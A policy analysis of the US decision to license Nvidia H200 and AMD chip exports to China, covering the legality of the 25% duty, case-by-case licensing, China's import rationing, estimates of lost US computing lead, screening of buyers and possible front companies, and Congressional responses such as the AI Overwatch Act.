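The US Constitution's Export Clause bars taxes on goods exported from any state. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its licensing powers, also forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application. Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, testified in December 2026 that he had cited both bans when the administration expected 15% of H20 revenue. Gooding (2026), in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*, quotes his objection that "there's no regulation, no statute" behind the demand. Teter said Nvidia never paid the 15%.

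For the H200, Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that this power includes charging fees on imports. In February 2026 it again described Section 232 as authorising duties, while ruling that a law on economic emergencies did not authorise them.

However, the duty does not fit the threat that the administration identified. The Commerce Secretary had found that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, but the proclamation exempts nearly all the chips that Americans use. The H200s bound for China enter the United States only because BIS requires testing there. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the government might be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", while the law allows it to impose tariffs to adjust imports.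 Trump had also announced the 25% payment two weeks before the secretary delivered his report.

The government can argue that the duty is not a licence fee because customs, not BIS, collects it, and because a company could avoid it by making its chips in the United States. Dong replies that the separation between customs and BIS is a formality, since the only route on which BIS will consider a licence for foreign-made chips requires exporters to pay the duty. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the ban on licence fees.

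The Supreme Court has interpreted the Export Clause broadly, striking down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exports because they burdened the process of exporting. But it permits general taxes that happen to affect exporters, and fees that pay for a government service. The 25% duty is hard to defend as a service fee because it rises with the value of the chip, and a private laboratory does the testing.

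Routing the chips through the United States gives the government an import to tax, but it also strengthens the constitutional objection. Some court decisions suggest that the Export Clause protects only goods leaving US soil. H20s went to China from Taiwan, but H200s leave from the United States. Dong also cites Supreme Court decisions that judge a tax by its practical effect rather than its label. The duty has a firmer legal basis than the 15% payment, but a court applying that test could well find that it violates one or both bans.

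It is unclear who could bring such a case. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, because the government could respond to a defeat by refusing their licences. Dong argues that rival chipmakers, cloud companies, US chip buyers and some states could show that the arrangement harms them, but the Congressional Research Service is less certain that anyone has the legal right to sue. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, but only for access to company records.

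Members of Congress have also challenged the arrangement. One House bill would prohibit licences for certain chips unless Congress approved them. In November 2026 the senior Democrats on two committees that oversee taxation opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia (Law360, *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*). After Teter's testimony, Representative Gregory Meeks accused Nvidia and Trump of violating the constitutional limits on export fees (Shilov 2026, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*).

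### A published limit compared with case-by-case permission

Exporters could sell chips below the lowest 2023 thresholds to most Chinese buyers without individual permission, but a chip below the 2026 limits only qualifies for review. BIS and other agencies can still refuse any application.

Case-by-case review gives officials powers that a performance threshold does not. They can limit quantities, reject a suspicious buyer or stop approving sales if American customers run short. They can also refuse a chip that, like the H20, stays within every published limit but has some other valuable strength. But the control is strict only if officials are willing to refuse sales, and they may be under pressure from a president who wants the sales and the revenue.

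Companies can negotiate more under this system. With a fixed threshold, Nvidia could change its design or lobby for a new rule, but it could not bargain over an individual sale. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that US licences allow up to 100,000 H200 chips per buyer, although the published rule contains no such number. The payment was negotiable too. Teter testified that Trump had asked how extra fees of 5%, 10%, 15% or 25% would affect Nvidia's business.

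Chinese buyers took part in drafting the security conditions. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Kessler sent Teter proposed conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. Teter passed them to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits, and he later presented their position on a call with several US agencies. The summary comes from the committee's Republican majority, whose chairman has criticised Nvidia's compliance. Consulting buyers can show officials whether a condition is workable, but these companies were commenting on restrictions meant to control their own use of the chips.

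Nvidia could design the H20 to a published limit, although officials overrode it in April 2025. Under the new system, the company can calculate whether a chip is eligible for review, but it cannot predict whether officials will approve a sale, how many chips they will allow or what conditions they will add. Trump can also change the duty by proclamation. Even an approved licence does not guarantee deliveries. Kessler said in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

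The public can also see less than under a published threshold. With a threshold, outsiders can check from a datasheet whether a chip needs a licence, even if they do not know how many the company sells. The January rule is public, but US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, including the quantities and conditions in them. The committee published its account of the Chinese companies' edits only in December 2026, months after the first H200s had reached China.

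## The arguments over H200 sales and the first year's evidence

In December 2025, many people debating H200 sales assumed that China would buy hundreds of thousands of the chips. By December 2026, the Chinese government had let in only a small share of the chips American officials had licensed. The first year therefore offers more evidence about how the two governments handle the trade than about what large numbers of H200s would do in Chinese data centres.

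### Chinese dependence on Nvidia and the effect on Huawei

Supporters hoped that sales would keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software and take customers from Huawei. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that Huawei's progress was a major reason for the decision, because its newest systems were said to match the H200 and even one of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Officials considered options ranging from no exports to selling enough chips to "overwhelm" Huawei. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank in Washington, argued that the American ban "had been achieving exactly what China wanted", and a ban does at least protect Huawei from its strongest competitor.

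The House Select Committee on China (2025) disputed this in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It called Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 910D, "a step backward in capability" from the 910C, and took this as a sign that Chinese factories could not make the 910C at scale without illegally obtained Taiwanese chips. It also cited a report that the Chinese government was rationing production at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. If Chinese production is this limited, H200 sales, like B30A sales, would take little revenue from Huawei.

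The plan also needed China's cooperation. Within weeks of Trump's announcement, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said China was rejecting the H200 in favour of domestic chips, according to Particle News. In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chip, but none had received any.

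The Chinese government began to relax its position in the summer. In July officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese chips for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that total approvals might stay below 200,000. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000. China's economic planning agency approves every purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, and regulators want buyers to keep most of their US-approved chips outside the mainland. They have pointed buyers to Hong Kong, but it lacks the electricity to run so many chips.

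By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong. China now has its own case-by-case approval system, so a buyer needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments.

China's import rules work against the supporters' plan. Regulators admit H200s for training, which domestic chips do worst, and reserve inference for Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Nvidia thus fills a gap that Huawei cannot, and Huawei keeps its customers. In August, James judged that the imports had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips were already taking over the market.

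Supporters can fairly answer that Chinese regulators would not ration the H200 unless they feared dependence on it. Chinese companies still want the chip. At the end of October an unofficial seller was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. But American officials cannot use that demand to make Chinese companies dependent on the chip while the Chinese government controls imports.

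### The lead in computing power

Critics worried most about the computing power China would gain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* called the H200 far better at training than any other chip available in China, and noted that the United States separately bans exports of the chip's high-bandwidth memory. At a January hearing, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if Nvidia sold its chips freely to the Chinese Communist Party, the party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

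ITIF replied that the H200 belongs to a design family first released in 2022, so China would get good American chips but not the best ones. This is true of each chip, but buyers can link many chips together, so the quantity matters at least as much as the quality of each one.

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimated how many chips could go to China under the rule limiting exports to half of US sales. It assumed that American customers had bought a little under two million H200s and AMD MI325Xs in the previous year, which would allow exports of about 890,000. IAPS concluded that exports on this scale would seriously strengthen China's most advanced AI. The rule counts all US sales since each chip's launch, so the true ceiling may be higher.

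The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of normally confidential licensing records on 19 November 2026. According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), companies had applied to sell 3,444,160 chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about one in four. Nvidia had asked to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent and received permission for 75,000.

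EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main approvals:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | |
| Kuaishou | | 75,000 |
| DiDi | | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | |
| BYD | 4,000 | |

The four AMD approvals total 300,000, which leaves almost 580,000 for Nvidia. This matches the Washington Post figure cited in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). Because the figure 75,000 recurs, officials were apparently limiting how many chips each buyer could get from each supplier. ByteDance and Tencent could each double their allowance by buying from both suppliers.

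The total approved by May was already close to IAPS's estimate of the most that the rule would allow. If that estimate is about right, officials had approved nearly as many chips as they could, even though they had rejected or delayed three-quarters of those requested.

The records, dated 11 May, list the licences as "Approved, not shipped". Quaggin reports that Kessler still described shipments as trivial in July.

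The Institute for Progress' model of the American lead, built for its B30A study, gives a rough idea of how much each of these numbers matters. The model measures chips in B300-equivalents. By total processing performance (TPP), an H200 equals 0.29 of a B300 (15,832 ÷ 54,000) and an MI325X equals 0.39. The table adds the chips to the 167,000 B300-equivalents that the institute expected China to make in 2026. It assumes that every requested chip is an H200 and that American buyers still get all of their 5.17 million B300-equivalents.

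| H200s and MI325Xs reaching China in 2026 | B300-equivalents | US lead without smuggling | US lead with smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31 times | 11.7 times |
| 50,000 (five buyers with 10,000 each) | 15,000 | 28 times | 11.3 times |
| 200,000 (the reported Chinese ceiling) | 59,000 | 23 times | 10.3 times |
| 879,868 (licensed by May) | 286,000 | 11 times | 7.1 times |
| 3,444,160 (requested by May) | 1,010,000 | 4.4 times | 3.6 times |

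On these assumptions, the known deliveries barely changed the lead, but the licensed chips would have cut it by well over a third. Smuggled chips, estimated at about 276,000 B300-equivalents, matter far more than the H200s that have legally reached the mainland. The table probably understates the effect of sales somewhat, because TPP counts the B300's 4-bit mode and because making H200s might reduce the supply of Blackwell chips to American buyers.

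The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal about 176,000 B300-equivalents, slightly more than the institute expected Chinese factories to produce in all of 2026. The critics' forecast has not come true so far, mainly because the Chinese government has kept those chips out of the mainland, but it could still let them in.

### Screening of buyers

BIS says its conditions keep H200s away from military users. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the January hearing that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, as The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports. McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, considered the January rule unenforceable.

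The licensing records strengthened the critics' case. BIS had approved sales to Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), and a listing does not itself bar a company from buying American chips. But Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu also rent out computing power, so whether a military user gains access to their H200s depends largely on how well these companies check their customers.

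The committee also said that Nvidia's applications relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling. It named New Matrix, Maginfra and Aivres Systems, which appear on several applications, and cited public reports that these firms might divert chips.

New York Times reporters visited New Matrix's registered address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, and found an empty grey shell with wires hanging from the ceiling (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026, *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, a Turkish translation of their article). The company was 17 months old, and the building's directory did not list it. New Matrix had nonetheless passed the Commerce Department's review and received permission to build H200s into AI servers.

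Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises the rest of the investigation. Corporate records connect two of New Matrix's main owners to companies associated with Wise Road, a private equity firm that the Commerce Department put on its Entity List in 2024. American companies need a licence to ship to firms on that list, which officials usually refuse to grant. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for firms tied to Wise Road. In September the reporters had found an apparently unused office at the address of Maginfra, which analysts link to Inspur, a server maker on the same list. Other approved companies had ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers.

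The findings cast doubt on the review, although an empty office does not prove that anyone diverted chips. AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026) also notes that the reporting gives no chip count for New Matrix. Server assemblers handle the chips before the final buyer receives them, so a front company at this stage could divert them even if BIS had screened the buyer perfectly. Checking whether a company occupies its registered address is also one of the simplest tests an official could apply.

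Pressure to move quickly may have contributed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Case-by-case review works only if officials have the time and freedom to refuse a sale.

BIS told The New York Times that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. It pointed to $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and more than 90 new enforcement officers. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, argued that China's armed forces would have no good reason to rely on US products. After the committee's release, Nvidia added that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. In these replies, neither BIS nor Nvidia explained how New Matrix passed the review. Rizzo's point is reasonable for weapons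 that must work in a war, but the military could still use H200s for research or planning that does not depend on a steady supply.

Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* quotes Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, as doubting that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was "doing the due diligence needed" to enforce the licence terms. On 30 November Nvidia announced a national security team to assess its products and customers, and said it was hiring a chief compliance officer. *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (Yildirim, 2026) links the changes to a national security scandal around Huang, whom the company had just reinstated as chief executive.

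### Revenue for taxpayers and American companies

Trump presented the 25% payment as a benefit to taxpayers. Suppose importers declare a value of between $20,000 and $30,000 per H200. The upper end looks plausible, since an eight-chip server cost about 2 million yuan in China in late 2025, or roughly $35,000 per chip with the rest of the server included. The duty would then be $5,000 to $7,500 per chip:

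- $100 million to $150 million on the 20,000 chips for ByteDance and Tencent
- $2.9 billion to $4.4 billion on all the Nvidia chips that BIS had licensed by May
- $3 billion to $4.5 billion on the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Even the largest of these sums is less than a tenth of one per cent of annual federal spending.

The Hong Kong chips make the actual revenue hard to estimate. The government keeps the duty even if a chip never reaches the mainland, so if the 600,000 chips followed the licensed route, it has already collected billions. But Kessler said in mid-July that shipments to Hong Kong were also trivial, and AiSeek reports that H200 shipments to China-based customers made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July. Most of the stockpile must therefore have arrived later or by some other route.

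Because of the same stockpile, Nvidia's revenue from China could greatly exceed the value of the chips on the mainland. A Chinese company that takes delivery in Hong Kong has bought the chips, regardless of where regulators later let it use them. If Nvidia still owns the stockpile, however, it has not yet sold those chips. Its full accounts for the following quarter might have helped to show which is the case, but Novak (2026), in *Nvidia Misses Key SEC Filing Deadline for First Time*, reports that the company failed to file them by 4 December because of weaknesses in its financial controls.

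Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, so new duty payments from its sales should also stop. At the same assumed prices, the Hong Kong chips are worth $12 billion to $18 billion. If Nvidia owns them and cannot sell them elsewhere, its loss could exceed the $4.5 billion it recorded on the H20.

Other American companies had reason to oppose the sales from the start. Albergotti (2025) reports in *The biggest fear in the AI race is not sending chips* that executives at leading US AI developers expected H200s to help companies such as Alibaba compete with them in other countries. So few H200s are in mainland China that they can have contributed little to this competition yet. But the gains for taxpayers and Nvidia depend on sales large enough to create the risks that critics describe.

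### Congress and the bargaining-chip charge

Before Trump approved H200 sales to China, Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip companies to serve US customers before selling abroad. The bill had support in both parties, but Nvidia opposed it, and negotiators dropped it from the fiscal 2026 defence law, as Roll Call (2026) reports. BIS later adopted a weaker version, requiring exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders.

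Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump's announcement. The bill treats chip exports like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before allowing any chip at least as capable as the H20 to be sold to adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). According to the fuller version of the Roll Call article in ArcaMax, the bill would also restore published performance limits. Companies would need a licence to export chips above one threshold and could not export chips above a higher one. The text that Mast's committee approved in January 2026 would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

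Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, so opponents of a sale he supports would normally need two-thirds of both chambers. The notification requirement might matter more, because Congress would learn about sales before they happened. As it was, Mast published the licensing records six months after BIS had compiled them.

Sacks endorsed a social media post arguing that the bill would limit Trump's ability to position the United States against China. Mast answered that Sacks could advise the president to sell H200s but that "I advise the opposite". In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got the act into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*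 (2026), the full House had passed its own defence bill by mid-October, while the Senate version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. The act could still be dropped from the final text, as the GAIN AI Act was a year earlier.

In July, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, more broadly accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip in broader negotiations with China". His main evidence, reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), was that the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had also found that the department was holding off on listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, because the administration did not want to raise tensions with China. Kessler replied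 that enforcing the existing list was important.

The timing supports Meeks, since Trump approved H200 sales just over a month after the trade truce with Xi. But it does not show that the approval was part of an agreed exchange, and the Chinese government's refusal to admit most of the chips suggests it did not value them highly as a concession. The delays in adding companies to the Entity List are stronger evidence, because the reported reason for them was diplomatic. Lutnick is due to testify publicly about the exports on 17 December, after talk of a Senate subpoena, according to Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*.
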